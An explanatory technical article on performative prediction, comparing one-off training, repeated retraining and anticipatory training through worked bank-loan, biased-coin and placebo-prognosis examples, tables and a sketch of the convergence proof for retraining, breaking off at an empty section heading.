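# Retraining when a model changes its own data: repeated and one-off risk minimisation as feedback grows

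## How a deployed model changes its data, and three ways to train for it

Performative prediction is the branch of machine learning that studies models whose predictions change the outcomes they predict. The standard example is a bank that estimates each loan applicant's risk of default and charges riskier applicants a higher interest rate. The higher rate makes the loan harder to repay, so the applicant becomes more likely to default. A model fitted to the bank's old loans will therefore underestimate default among the applicants it marks as risky, even if it described the old loans perfectly. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to introduce the subject.

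Interest rates are only one way the model changes its data. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that the bank could perhaps handle the effect of interest rates by adding the rate to the model's inputs. Applicants who learn how the model scores them and change their payment habits to suit are a harder problem, because their behaviour breaks the correlations that the model learned from past customers.

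A bank in this position can train its model once and leave it unchanged, retrain it on each new batch of loans, or predict how borrowers will respond to the model and train for that response. The terms for comparing these options developed from an older argument about economic forecasts.

### Forecasts that alter their own outcomes

In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In 1928 Morgenstern argued that theory and statistics alone could never make economic forecasting possible, since any forecast published with enough authority would change the activity it described. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, replied in 1954 that a public forecast can still come true. Their only condition was that the outcome vary continuously with the forecast.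 If forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1, the graph of outcome against forecast is an unbroken line from the left side of a square to the right side. That line must meet the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast.

Suppose the bank issues a single forecast for a whole class of borrowers. Without a charge for risk, 6% of them would default, and each percentage point of forecast risk adds 0.4 points to the default rate. A forecast of 6% is then too low, because it produces a default rate of 6 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4%. A forecast of 10% is correct, because it produces a rate of 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 10%.

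In 2020 Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt extended this problem to supervised learning, where a model predicts each person's outcome from that person's features. Both features and outcomes can now change in response to the model. The available models may also be too simple to predict perfectly, in which case a model that fits the data it produces may not be the best one to deploy.

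### The distribution map and performative risk

Write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and z for a data point, such as one borrower's finances together with the fact of default or repayment. The distribution map D assigns to each θ the distribution of data, D(θ), that results from deploying the model with those parameters. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model predicts one data point. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

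PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θ)

The parameters enter twice here, once through the loss and once through the data. Decoupled performative risk separates the two roles by letting one model produce the data while another is under test:

DPR(θ, φ) = average of ℓ(z; φ) over z drawn from D(θ)

When the same model fills both roles, decoupled risk is just performative risk, so PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ).

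*Introduction to Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic, 2024) uses a teaching model in which the average of the data moves in proportion to the forecast and the spread stays fixed. The bank's single forecast fits this model. Let z be the default rate at one branch and θ the forecast, both in percentage points, and let the loss be ½(z − θ)². Before the bank charged for risk, branches averaged 6%, so 6% was the best single forecast. Once the bank acts on that forecast, branches average 8.4%. The forecast is now 2.4 points below the average, which adds ½ × 2.4² = 2.88 to the average loss. No test on the old data could reveal this extra loss, because those data date from before the bank acted on the forecast.

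The distribution map leaves out the effects of earlier deployments, so deploying the same model twice gives the same data whatever the bank deployed in between. It also leaves out how long the data takes to respond to a new model. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that traffic may settle within hours of a change in a navigation system's advice, while loan applicants may take years to adapt to a new credit model. Finally, the map assumes that only the model changes the data. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, relax this assumption by drawing a share α of the data from a distribution that drifts for outside reasons, such as seasons or policy, and only the remaining 1 − α from D(θ).

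### Three ways to train

One-off training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the model with the lowest average loss on data from before deployment:

θ_ERM = the φ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; φ) over the old data

Old data are all it needs.

Repeated risk minimisation (RRM) refits the model each round to the data that the previous model produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the φ that minimises DPR(θₜ, φ)

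This formula assumes that the distribution D(θₜ) is known exactly. With a finite sample each round, the procedure becomes repeated empirical risk minimisation (RERM). Both versions need repeated deployments, which can be harder to come by than data. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of a large social media platform that might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year.

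Anticipatory training minimises performative risk directly:

θ_PO = the θ that minimises PR(θ)

To do this, the developer has to know something about D(θ) for models that nobody has deployed. The developer can get this knowledge by assuming a form for the response. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, consider a patient whose illness becomes more likely to progress after a bleak prognosis. The prognosis raises the chance of progression from p to (1 − a)p + a, so with a = 0.2, a 30% chance becomes 44%. A developer who knows that rule can estimate the performative risk of any candidate classifier from one batch of original data, with no trial deployments. Kirev and colleagues call the resulting method performative empirical risk minimisation (PERM).

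Without such a rule, the developer has to learn the response from experience. The developer can deploy slightly altered models and measure how the loss changes, as in the methods that Lee and Zrnic analyse, or fit a model of people's behaviour to data from several deployments. According to Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic, a behavioural model usually needs less data, but if its form is wrong, the resulting error remains however much data the developer collects.

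Anticipatory training accounts for feedback before deployment, while retraining responds to it afterwards. In the formula for RRM, θₜ stays fixed while φ varies, so the calculation treats the data from the last deployment as though they would stay the same after the update, although the update will change them again. The bank starts with a forecast of 6%, observes defaults of 8.4%, and retrains to 8.4%. Defaults then rise to 9.36%, the bank retrains to 9.36%, and defaults rise to 9.74%. Each new forecast would have been right for the previous round. If the bank had known the figure of 0.4 at the outset, it could have solved θ = 6 + 0.4θ and deployed 10% straight away.

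Hardt and Mendler-Dünner express the difference as an identity. If θ is the model now in use and φ a candidate to replace it, then

PR(φ) = DPR(θ, φ) + [PR(φ) − DPR(θ, φ)]

The term DPR(θ, φ) is the candidate's loss under present conditions, and reducing it is called learning. The bracketed term is the change in loss from the shift the candidate will cause, and reducing it is called steering. RRM minimises only DPR(θ, φ), while anticipatory training minimises the whole sum.

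### Stable points and performative optima

A stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because it is already the best fit to the data it produces. That is, θ is stable if no φ makes DPR(θ, φ) lower than DPR(θ, θ). The performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk. A model's excess risk is its performative risk minus that of the optimum, so it is never negative.

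In the bank's case, 10% is both stable and optimal because the forecast changes the average default rate but not the spread. In general, stable and optimal models differ, and a stable model can perform much worse than an optimal one.

Stable and optimal models also differ in how easily a developer can recognise them. To check for stability, the bank collects data under the current model, fits a new one, and sees whether the new one does better on those data. This check cannot establish optimality, which depends on how every other model would perform on the data it would itself produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable points to echo chambers because the data collected there never give the developer a reason to change the model, even when a better one exists.

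### Measuring the strength of the feedback

Measuring how strongly a model changes its data requires a distance between distributions, usually the Wasserstein-1 distance, also called the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of sand, this is the least average distance the sand has to travel to turn one pile into the other. For example, if a default counts as 1 and a repayment as 0, and the default rate rises from 20% to 30%, a tenth of the sand has to move from 0 to 1, so the distance is 0.1.

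Sensitivity, written ε, is the most that the data distribution can move, in this distance, per unit change in the model's parameters:

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖ for every pair of models θ and θ′

When the bank raises its forecast from 5% to 10%, the default rate at every branch rises by 2 percentage points, so ε = 2/5 = 0.4.

Because a distance has no sign, ε does not distinguish self-fulfilling feedback, where a prediction makes the predicted outcome more likely, from self-defeating feedback, where it makes the outcome less likely. Some American school districts predict which pupils will fail to graduate and give those pupils extra help. Suppose that 6% would drop out without help and that each percentage point of forecast risk lowers the dropout rate by 0.4 points. Sensitivity is 0.4 again, but repeated retraining now gives forecasts of 6%, 3.6%, 4.56% and 4.18%, which alternate above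 and below the stable value of about 4.29%.

Some responses have no finite ε. Farina and Perdomo stress that decision-makers often act on a threshold, as when doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a fixed level. Suppose doctors treat patients at a forecast of 10% or more, and treatment lowers the rate of illness by 3 percentage points. Moving the forecast from 9.99% to 10.01% then changes the rate of illness by 150 times as much as the forecast changed, and a smaller step across the threshold gives an even larger ratio. They conclude that the assumption of a smooth response, which most theorems make, is false in many practical applications.

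Two further constants describe the loss function. Strong convexity, γ, is the minimum curvature of the loss in the parameters, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from its best fit. The bank's loss, ½(z − θ)², has γ = 1, so a forecast 2 points away from the best fit raises the average loss by ½ × 1 × 2² = 2. When γ is small, the loss is nearly flat around its minimum, and a slight change in the data can move the best fit a long way.

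Smoothness, β, limits how fast the gradient of the loss (its slope in the parameters) changes. For the bank, the gradient is θ − z, so a branch whose default rate is 3 points higher changes the gradient by 3, and β = 1. *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions* (Drusvyatskiy and Xiao, 2020) uses the same loss in two dimensions and also finds both constants equal to 1. Perdomo and colleagues apply β to changes in the parameters as well as the data, so β must be at least as large as γ. Farina and Perdomo apply it only to changes in the data.

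The normalised feedback strength combines the three constants:

ρ = εβ/γ

Perdomo and colleagues proved that after one round of retraining, two models differ by at most ρ times as much as they did before. For the bank, ρ = 0.4 × 1/1 = 0.4. Retraining moves starting forecasts of 5% and 10% to 8% and 10%, so a gap of 5 points becomes a gap of 2. When ρ is below 1, such gaps shrink every round, so retraining settles on a single stable point. Dividing by γ also means ρ doesn't depend on the units of the loss, since doubling the loss doubles both β and γ.

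### Other scales and other letters

Measuring sensitivity against parameters is convenient for proofs but awkward in practice, because borrowers rarely see a model's parameters and two sets of parameters can give identical predictions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) instead measures sensitivity against changes in predictions, and replaces Wasserstein distance with the chi-squared divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same data. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) uses the same scale. Its counterpart of ρ is √ε·M/γ, where M is the largest gradient of the loss with respect to the prediction, so quadrupling ε only doubles this factor. Kirev and colleagues don't use ε. They set the strength and direction of the response with four constants in their response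 rule. A value of 0.5 in one paper may therefore describe much stronger or weaker feedback than 0.5 in another.

Even papers that share the Wasserstein scale don't all use the same letter for sensitivity. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) and *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) both use L.

| Source | Sensitivity | Smoothness | Strong convexity | Ratio of the three |
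|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perdomo and colleagues | ε | β | γ | εβ/γ, without a letter |
| Drusvyatskiy and Xiao | γ | β | α | ρ |
| Anagnostides and colleagues | L | β | α | ρ |
| Farina and Perdomo | L | β | γ | ρ |
| *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* | L | β | γ | ρ |
| Lee and Zrnic | ε | β with subscript z | μ | γ, reduced to allow for outside drift |

Farina and Perdomo reserve ε for the accuracy of a solution. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao call a stable point an equilibrium. Lee and Zrnic reverse the arguments of decoupled risk, so the model under test comes first.

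### When one method beats another

One method beats another at a given round if its model in use at that round has the lower performative risk. A claim that one method beats another must state the number of rounds, as the bank's excess risk shows. In the last column, the bank trains in anticipation but believes each point of forecast adds only 0.2 points to the default rate, half the true figure. It then deploys a forecast of 7.5% and sees defaults of 9%.

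| Round | One-off training | Retraining | Anticipatory, response known | Anticipatory, response underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.88 | 2.88 | 0 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 2.88 | 0.46 | 0 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 2.88 | 0.07 | 0 | 1.13 |

Retraining and one-off training perform equally well in round 1, because both deploy the same first model. Training on the mistaken anticipatory forecast does better than either in round 1, but retraining beats both from round 2. Whether the bank should care more about round 1 or round 3 depends on how long a round lasts. If it takes three years to see which borrowers default, the bank runs the poor first model for three years before retraining helps.

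Performative risk also measures only how well a model predicts, not how borrowers fare. A lender that charged a risky group so much that nearly all of them defaulted could predict their defaults almost perfectly.

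## Three small models in which the gap can be calculated exactly

For most models, nobody can calculate the performative optimum, or exactly how far one-off training or retraining falls short of it. The three published set-ups below are simple enough to solve on paper. In the first, retraining eventually closes the whole gap, provided the feedback is not too strong. It closes part of the gap in the second and none of it in the third. The set-ups come from the papers named with them, but the excess risks, cut-offs and worked numbers are new calculations unless credited to a source.

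### Predicting a mean that moves

*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) tests its algorithms on a general version of the bank's forecasting problem. The data follow a normal distribution with average m + εθ and standard deviation σ, where θ is the forecast, and the loss is again ½(z − θ)². In the bank's case, m = 6 and ε = 0.4.

The average loss has two parts. One comes from the spread of the data, which no forecast can reduce, and the other from the distance between the forecast and the average:

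PR(θ) = ½σ² + ½(m + εθ − θ)²

The second part is zero when θ = m/(1 − ε), which is both the stable point and the performative optimum, as 10% was for the bank. For any other forecast, the second part equals the excess risk.

One-off training deploys θ = m, the average before deployment. The average then moves to m + εm, and the forecast misses it by εm. Retraining raises the forecast by εm, but the average moves again, by ε times as much, so the new forecast misses by ε²m. After k retrainings the miss is ε^(k+1)·m, and the excess risk is

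½m²ε^(2k+2)

Each round therefore multiplies the excess risk by ε². With m = 1, the figures are:

| Feedback ε | One-off training | Retrained once | Retrained twice | Anticipatory training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.00005 | below 0.000001 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.008 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.328 | 0.266 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.72 | 1.04 | 1.49 | 0 |

At ε = 0.1, a single retraining removes 99% of the excess risk. At ε = 0.5 that takes four retrainings, and at ε = 0.9 it takes 22. A bank that needs three years to see which borrowers default would need 66 years for those 22 retrainings. Retraining beats one-off training in all three cases and eventually converges, but its advantage over a realistic period can be small.

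At ε = 1.2 the advantage reverses, and a developer who trained once and stopped would do better than one who kept retraining. The forecasts rise from 1 to 2.2 to 3.64 and keep growing, while the optimum is −5. (A forecast of −5 is correct because it produces an average of 1 + 1.2 × (−5) = −5.) Each retraining moves the forecast further from the optimum. In this model ρ = |ε|, so the reversal happens at the general threshold ρ = 1.

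Anticipatory training can still work when feedback is strong. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) analyses the case m = 0 and σ = 1, where the performative risk is ½(1 − ε)²θ² plus a constant. This curve has a single minimum unless ε = 1, so a developer who knows ε can find the optimum easily. Retraining on the same problem multiplies the forecast by ε each round and diverges when |ε| is above 1.

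In the borderline case ε = −1, the forecast alternates between m and 0 and misses by m every time, so retraining neither helps nor hurts. In the other borderline case, ε = 1, the average is m above the forecast whatever the forecast is, so no stable point exists and all forecasts are equally bad.

Elsewhere the sign of ε does not affect the excess risk, because ε is squared in the formula. With m = 1 and ε = −0.5, the forecasts alternate around ⅔, much as the school dropout forecasts did around their stable value, but the excess risks are the same as for ε = 0.5. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give a traffic example in which an app predicts a slow trip, fewer drivers take the route, and the trip speeds up. In that example too, the stable forecast is optimal.

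A developer can also work out ε from the forecasts. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves that two retrainings are enough when the average outcome responds linearly to the forecast. At ε = 1.2, the forecast changes by 1.2 and then by 1.44, and the ratio of the second change to the first is ε. Subtracting ε times the first forecast, 1.2 × 1, from the second forecast, 2.2, gives m = 1, and m/(1 − ε) gives −5. A developer whose retraining was diverging could therefore stop after two rounds and deploy the right forecast. The method assumes that each round yields the exact average, but a finite sample gives only an estimate.

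### When sampling error hides the gap

An average estimated from n observations has a standard error of σ/√n. One-off training aims at m when it should aim at m/(1 − ε), so it misses by εm/(1 − ε) even with unlimited data. For positive m and ε between 0 and 1, this miss is smaller than the sampling error when

ε/(1 − ε) < σ/(m√n)

With m = σ = 1 and n = 100, the right-hand side is 0.1, so the crossover is at about ε = 0.09. With 10,000 observations, the crossover falls to about 0.01. The simulations by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues used m = 10 and σ = 0.1, and with so little noise the crossover is near 0.01 even for a single observation. Feedback that is negligible in a small, noisy dataset can therefore be the main source of error in a large one.

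Below the crossover, retraining still helps on average, but not by much. Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, derived the expected squared distance between a retrained forecast and the stable point when each round supplies n fresh observations. Multiplying their formula by ½(1 − ε)² converts it into expected excess risk after k retrainings:

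½m²ε^(2k+2) + ½(1 − ε)² · (σ²/n) · (1 − ε^(2k+2))/(1 − ε²)

The first term is the loss from feedback, as before, and the second is the loss from sampling. A fair comparison should also give one-off training the extra data that retraining uses. The next table makes this comparison for m = σ = 1, with excess risk in thousandths.

| Feedback ε | One-off, 100 observations | One-off, 200 observations | Retrained once, 100 observations a round |
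|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| 0.09 | 8.2 | 6.1 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 126 | 126 | 33 |

At ε = 0.03, a second hundred observations from before deployment reduce the loss much more than retraining does. The two uses of the data reduce it equally at about ε = 0.066. At ε = 0.5, doubling the original sample barely helps, because nearly all of the loss comes from estimating the wrong quantity.

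Sampling error also carries over from one round to the next. In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) split the error of a retrained model into the error of the latest sample and the effect of earlier errors on the data. In this model, an error of 0.1 in one forecast shifts the next average by 0.1ε, and retraining builds that shift into the next forecast. Kabra and Patel conclude that retraining on the same number of observations each round never settles exactly. They prove that it does settle if the sample grows each round, even slowly, or if the developer adds a steadily increasing penalty for moving away from the previous model.

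With noise in the data, the sign of the feedback starts to matter. After many rounds, the excess risk from sampling approaches

½(σ²/n) · (1 − ε)/(1 + ε)

At ε = 0.9 this is one nineteenth of what it would be without feedback, and at ε = −0.9 it is nineteen times as large. Self-fulfilling feedback moves the data towards a mistaken forecast, which reduces the loss from the mistake, while self-defeating feedback moves the data away from the forecast and increases it.

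Ordinary confidence intervals do not account for the model's effect on its data. With m = σ = 1, a 95% interval calculated from the 100 original observations contains m 95% of the time, but it contains the stable point only about 83% of the time at ε = 0.09 and about 29% at ε = 0.2. Gao and colleagues found similar failures in a synthetic population, a simulated educational programme and a language-model system that learned from responses it had helped to select. In each setting, the intervals for one-off training covered their own target well but could cover the stable point poorly.

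Noise also limits Hardt's method for finding ε. At ε = 0.1 with 100 observations a round, the first step between forecasts should be 0.1 and the second 0.01. The difference between two averages of 100 observations has a standard error of about 0.14, so the ratio of the steps would be a very poor estimate of ε. The method works best when feedback is strong or data are plentiful.

### A biased coin

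In the first model, the forecast changes the average of the data but not the spread. Kabra and Patel analysed the case where it changes both. Suppose each unit of forecast moves the average by ε and the standard deviation by s. The excess risk of the stable point is s²/(1 − ε)² times the performative risk of the optimum. With s = 0.1, the stable point has 4% more risk than the optimum at ε = 0.5, and 100% more at ε = 0.9.

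Yes-or-no outcomes always have this property, because their variance depends on their probability. An event with a 50% chance has a variance of 0.25, and one with a 90% chance has a variance of 0.09. So a forecast that changes the chance of default also changes how predictable default is.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. A feature X is either 1 or −1, and the chance of heads is ½ + mX + εθX. The model forecasts ½ + θX, so θ sets how far the forecast departs from even odds. The loss is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, without the factor of ½ used earlier. With m = 0.1 and no feedback (ε = 0), heads comes up 60% of the time when X = 1 and 40% of the time when X = −1.

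The average loss is the variance of the outcome plus the squared error of the forecast:

PR(θ) = [¼ − (m + εθ)²] + (m + εθ − θ)² = ¼ − 2mθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

For ε below ½, this is lowest at θ = m/(1 − 2ε). One-off training gives θ = m, the true slope in the old data. Each retraining replaces θ with m + εθ, as in the first model, so θ approaches m/(1 − ε). Perdomo and colleagues published all three values. Their condition that ε is below ½ − m keeps the optimal forecast a valid probability.

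Excess risk is (1 − 2ε) times the squared distance from the optimal slope. One-off training misses the optimal slope by 2εm/(1 − 2ε), and the stable point misses it by εm/[(1 − 2ε)(1 − ε)]. Their excess risks are therefore

one-off training: 4ε²m²/(1 − 2ε)

converged retraining: ε²m²/[(1 − 2ε)(1 − ε)²]

Dividing the second by the first gives 1/[4(1 − ε)²], the share of the excess risk that remains after retraining has converged. When ε is close to zero, this share is about a quarter. Retraining then halves the distance to the optimum, which removes three quarters of the excess risk because that risk is proportional to the square of the distance. As self-fulfilling feedback strengthens, the share removed falls, reaching one half at ε ≈ 0.29.

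| ε, with m = 0.1 | Stable slope | Optimal slope | Excess risk, one-off | Excess risk, converged retraining | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.083 | 0.071 | 0.00114 | 0.00020 | 83% |
| 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.125 | 0.00050 | 0.00015 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.167 | 0.00267 | 0.00104 | 61% |
| 0.3 | 0.143 | 0.250 | 0.00900 | 0.00459 | 49% |

As ε rises from 0.1 to 0.3, retraining removes a smaller share of the excess risk, but the amount it removes rises from 0.00035 to 0.0044. The risk left over grows even faster, from 0.00015 to 0.0046, and only anticipatory training can remove it. Most of retraining's benefit comes early. At ε = 0.3, the excess risk falls from 0.0090 to 0.0058 after one retraining and to 0.0049 after two, close to its limit of 0.0046.

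These differences are small compared with the total loss, most of which comes from the randomness of the coin. At ε = 0.3, a forecast of even odds has a loss of 0.25, and the optimum has 0.225. One-off training achieves 64% of that possible improvement, and converged retraining 82%.

The best slope is much steeper than the accurate one because it accepts some error in exchange for less uncertainty, as Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*. At ε = 0.3 and X = 1, the stable forecast is 64.3%, and heads comes up 64.3% of the time. The optimal forecast is 75%, and heads comes up 67.5% of the time. The error of 7.5 percentage points adds 0.0056 to the loss, but the outcome is easier to predict, with a variance 0.0102 lower than under the stable forecast, so the total loss is lower.

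Self-defeating feedback reverses the direction of the trade. At ε = −0.2, a confident forecast pushes the coin back towards even odds, which makes it harder to predict. The optimal forecast for X = 1 is therefore 57.1%, below the 58.6% rate at which heads then comes up.

### The same trade with a different starting point

Tsoy and colleagues solved a closely related model, which provides a check on the coin results and shows how much they depend on the old data. They measure the average of a binary outcome relative to even odds, so 0.1 means a 60% chance. A share |α| of the new average follows the forecast, or its opposite if α is negative, and the rest follows the underlying average s. They assume that the old data also had average s, so a developer who ignores the feedback forecasts s. The excess risk of this forecast is α²s²/(1 − 2α) for positive feedback and 9α²s²/(1 − 2α) for negative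 feedback, as long as the optimal forecast is not completely certain.

With s = 0.1 and |α| = 0.2, these come to 0.0007 under positive feedback and 0.0026 under negative feedback. The excess risk of one-off training is therefore nearly four times as large under negative feedback, whereas in the coin model it is less than half as large. The difference arises because a one-off forecast trained on the old data is already stable under positive feedback, where a forecast of 0.1 mixed with an underlying average of 0.1 gives 0.1 again. Retraining then gains nothing, and the excess risk matches the coin formula for the stable point with m = (1 − α)s. Under negative feedback, the same forecast pulls the average down to 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.06. If the underlying average stays at 0.1, retraining to convergence removes about 95% of the excess.

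The gap can become large under positive feedback. Tsoy and colleagues show that once α reaches 0.5, the best forecast is complete certainty. If α is 0.6 and an event has an underlying chance of 60%, retraining leaves the forecast at 60%, which is perfectly accurate and has a loss of 0.24. A forecast of 100% raises the actual chance to 84% and lowers the loss to 0.16, so the loss under retraining is 50% higher than the optimum's.

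These gains depend on people responding before the forecast is scored. Tsoy and colleagues also consider forecasts that change faster than people can adapt, such as estimates of road congestion. For a single such forecast, the current average is the best choice, and anticipatory training has no advantage. When the developer makes more than one forecast, it again has a reason to steer the outcome, because today's forecast affects how predictable tomorrow's outcome will be.

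### A prognosis that worsens the illness

The third model uses the placebo effect described by Kirev and colleagues. A prediction of progression raises a patient's chance of progression from p to (1 − a)p + a, while a prediction of remission leaves it at p. The loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, so performative risk is the error rate.

Each patient can be treated as a separate problem. A prediction of remission is wrong with probability p. A prediction of progression is wrong with probability 1 − [(1 − a)p + a], which simplifies to (1 − a)(1 − p). Progression is the better prediction when (1 − a)(1 − p) is less than p, that is, when

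p > (1 − a)/(2 − a)

One-off training ignores the effect and predicts progression when p exceeds ½. With a = 0.2, anticipatory training uses a cut-off of 0.444. For a patient with p = 0.47, one-off training predicts remission and is wrong 47% of the time. Anticipatory training predicts progression, which raises the chance of progression to 57.6%, and is wrong 42.4% of the time.

For the placebo effect, Kirev and colleagues' formula for performative risk reduces to the old rate of missed progressions plus (1 − a) times the old rate of false alarms. Anticipatory training is then ordinary classification in which false alarms count for less, because some of them come true.

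Now suppose the developer retrains, with a classifier flexible enough to make a separate prediction for each patient. Patients with p above ½ received a prediction of progression, so their chance of progression has risen and is still above ½. Patients with p below ½ received a prediction of remission, and their chance has not changed. The retrained classifier therefore makes the same predictions as before, so retraining stays at the one-off solution however strong the feedback is.

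The flexibility of the classifier does not matter. Deploying a classifier changes outcomes only by turning some of its false alarms into correct predictions. This change lowers any other classifier's error rate by at most as much as it lowers the deployed one's. A classifier that had the lowest error rate on the old data therefore still has the lowest on the new data, even if the developer can choose only among simple rules. The argument requires training to minimise the error rate itself. Software usually minimises a smoother substitute, such as logistic loss, and a simple model trained that way can change when the outcomes do.

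The gain from anticipatory training depends on the mix of patients. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the error rate is (2 − a)/8 for one-off training and (1 − a)/[2(2 − a)] for anticipatory training, a difference of a²/[8(2 − a)].

| Strength a | Anticipatory cut-off | Error rate, one-off or retrained | Error rate, anticipatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.444 | 22.5% | 22.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 18.8% | 16.7% |
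| 0.8 | 0.167 | 15.0% | 8.3% |
| 1 | 0 | 12.5% | 0% |

The error rate of the one-off classifier falls as the effect strengthens, so a developer who watched only that figure would think the model was improving. The error rate under anticipatory training falls faster. It reaches zero at a = 1, where the classifier predicts progression for everybody and everybody's illness does progress.

In that last case, with a = 0.5, anticipatory training gives a bleak prognosis to an additional sixth of all patients, those with p between 0.333 and 0.5. Per thousand patients, it makes about 21 fewer mistakes than one-off training, but about 49 more patients get worse. To account for this harm, a hospital would have to include it in the loss.

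Retraining can settle on a suboptimal cut-off even though the optimal one is also stable. With a = 0.2, a patient with p = 0.45 has a 56% chance of progression if the model predicts progression and a 45% chance if it predicts remission, so retraining would keep either prediction. Every cut-off between 0.375 and 0.5 is stable, including the optimal one at 0.444, so where retraining ends up depends entirely on where it starts.

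The feedback can be detected even though the classifier does not change. Among patients with p = 0.6, progression would rise to 68% after deployment when a = 0.2. A developer who compared outcomes before and after deployment could estimate a from that rise and then calculate the better cut-off.

### Why the three results differ

Retraining follows the same path in the first two models. With m = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, both give forecasts of 0.1, 0.13 and 0.139 on the way to 0.143. Hardt shows that with squared loss and a sufficiently flexible model, this path depends only on how the average outcome responds to the forecast. Whether the path ends at the optimum depends on the variance. In the first model the variance is fixed, so the only way to lower the loss is to make the forecast more accurate, which is what retraining does. In the coin model, the forecast can also lower the loss by changing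 the variance. Retraining treats the variance as given, so it stops once the forecast is accurate.

In the placebo model, retraining fails because patients hear a verdict instead of a probability. A patient with p = 0.4 hears the same prediction of remission as one with p = 0.1, and hearing it doesn't change either patient's chance of progression, so retraining leaves the prediction the same. Suppose instead that patients heard the estimated probability q and reacted in proportion to it, so that the chance of progression became p + aq(1 − p). With p = 0.4 and a = 0.5, repeated retraining would give estimates of 0.4, 0.52, 0.556 and so on, approaching 0.571. In this variant, the estimates end above one half exactly when p is above (1 − a)/(2 − a), the same cut-off that anticipatory training produced in the original model.

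## When repeated retraining is guaranteed to settle

The bank's forecasts settle at 10% because each retraining shrinks the gap to 40% of its previous size. Nobody can do that calculation directly for a model with thousands of parameters and an unknown response. Perdomo and colleagues proved a more general convergence result that needs no formula for the response, only limits on the response's strength and on the shape of the loss.

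Write G(θ) for the model that best fits the data D(θ), so that retraining replaces θ with G(θ). Suppose the distribution map has sensitivity ε and the loss has strong convexity γ and smoothness β. Then, for any two models θ and θ′,

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − θ′‖, where ρ = εβ/γ

If ρ is below 1, exactly one stable point exists, and retraining converges to it from any starting model.

### Why the gap shrinks

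Two hypothetical banks are identical except that one deploys model θ and the other deploys θ′. Each collects data under its own model and retrains. The proof compares the effect that pushes the retrained models apart with the effect that keeps them close together.

The two banks' data differ by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ in earth mover's distance, by the definition of sensitivity. Moving a data point by one unit changes the gradient of its loss by at most β. So if each bank tests the same model on its own data, the average gradients they measure differ by at most εβ‖θ − θ′‖.

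The second bank's new model, G(θ′), is the best fit to that bank's data, so its average gradient there is zero. On the first bank's data, the size of its average gradient can therefore be at most εβ‖θ − θ′‖. (The full proof also covers best fits at the edge of the permitted range, where the gradient need not be zero.)

Strong convexity supplies the pull. The gradient on the first bank's data must grow by at least γ for each unit of distance from that bank's best fit, G(θ). A model with a small gradient must therefore be close to G(θ):

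γ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ εβ‖θ − θ′‖

Dividing by γ gives the theorem. Each retraining step is at most ρ times as long as the one before, so the steps add up to a finite distance and the models approach a limit. That limit is the stable point, so the theorem also proves that a stable point exists.

After t rounds, the distance to the stable point is at most ρᵗ times the starting distance. Perdomo and colleagues use this to show that retraining needs at most log(d/r)/(1 − ρ) rounds, rounded up, to get from a distance d to within a distance r. The next table applies both formulas to a hundredfold reduction in distance.

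| ρ | Rounds until ρᵗ falls below 1% | Rounds by the simpler formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 44 | 47 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 461 |

A guarantee of convergence is of little practical use when ρ is close to 1. A lender that retrained every month would need seven months to get close to a stable model at ρ = 0.5, and 38 years at ρ = 0.99.

The theorem also doesn't show whether retraining has lower performative risk than one-off training, because it limits only a model's distance from the stable point. Suppose every outcome was 1 before deployment, and a forecast θ then produces outcomes with average 1 + 0.5θ and standard deviation 0.5θ. Under squared loss with the usual factor of ½, ρ is about 0.58, so retraining must settle, and its forecasts rise from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and towards 2. The performative risk doubles, from 0.25 at the one-off forecast of 1 to 0.5 at the stable forecast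 of 2.

### What goes wrong without each assumption

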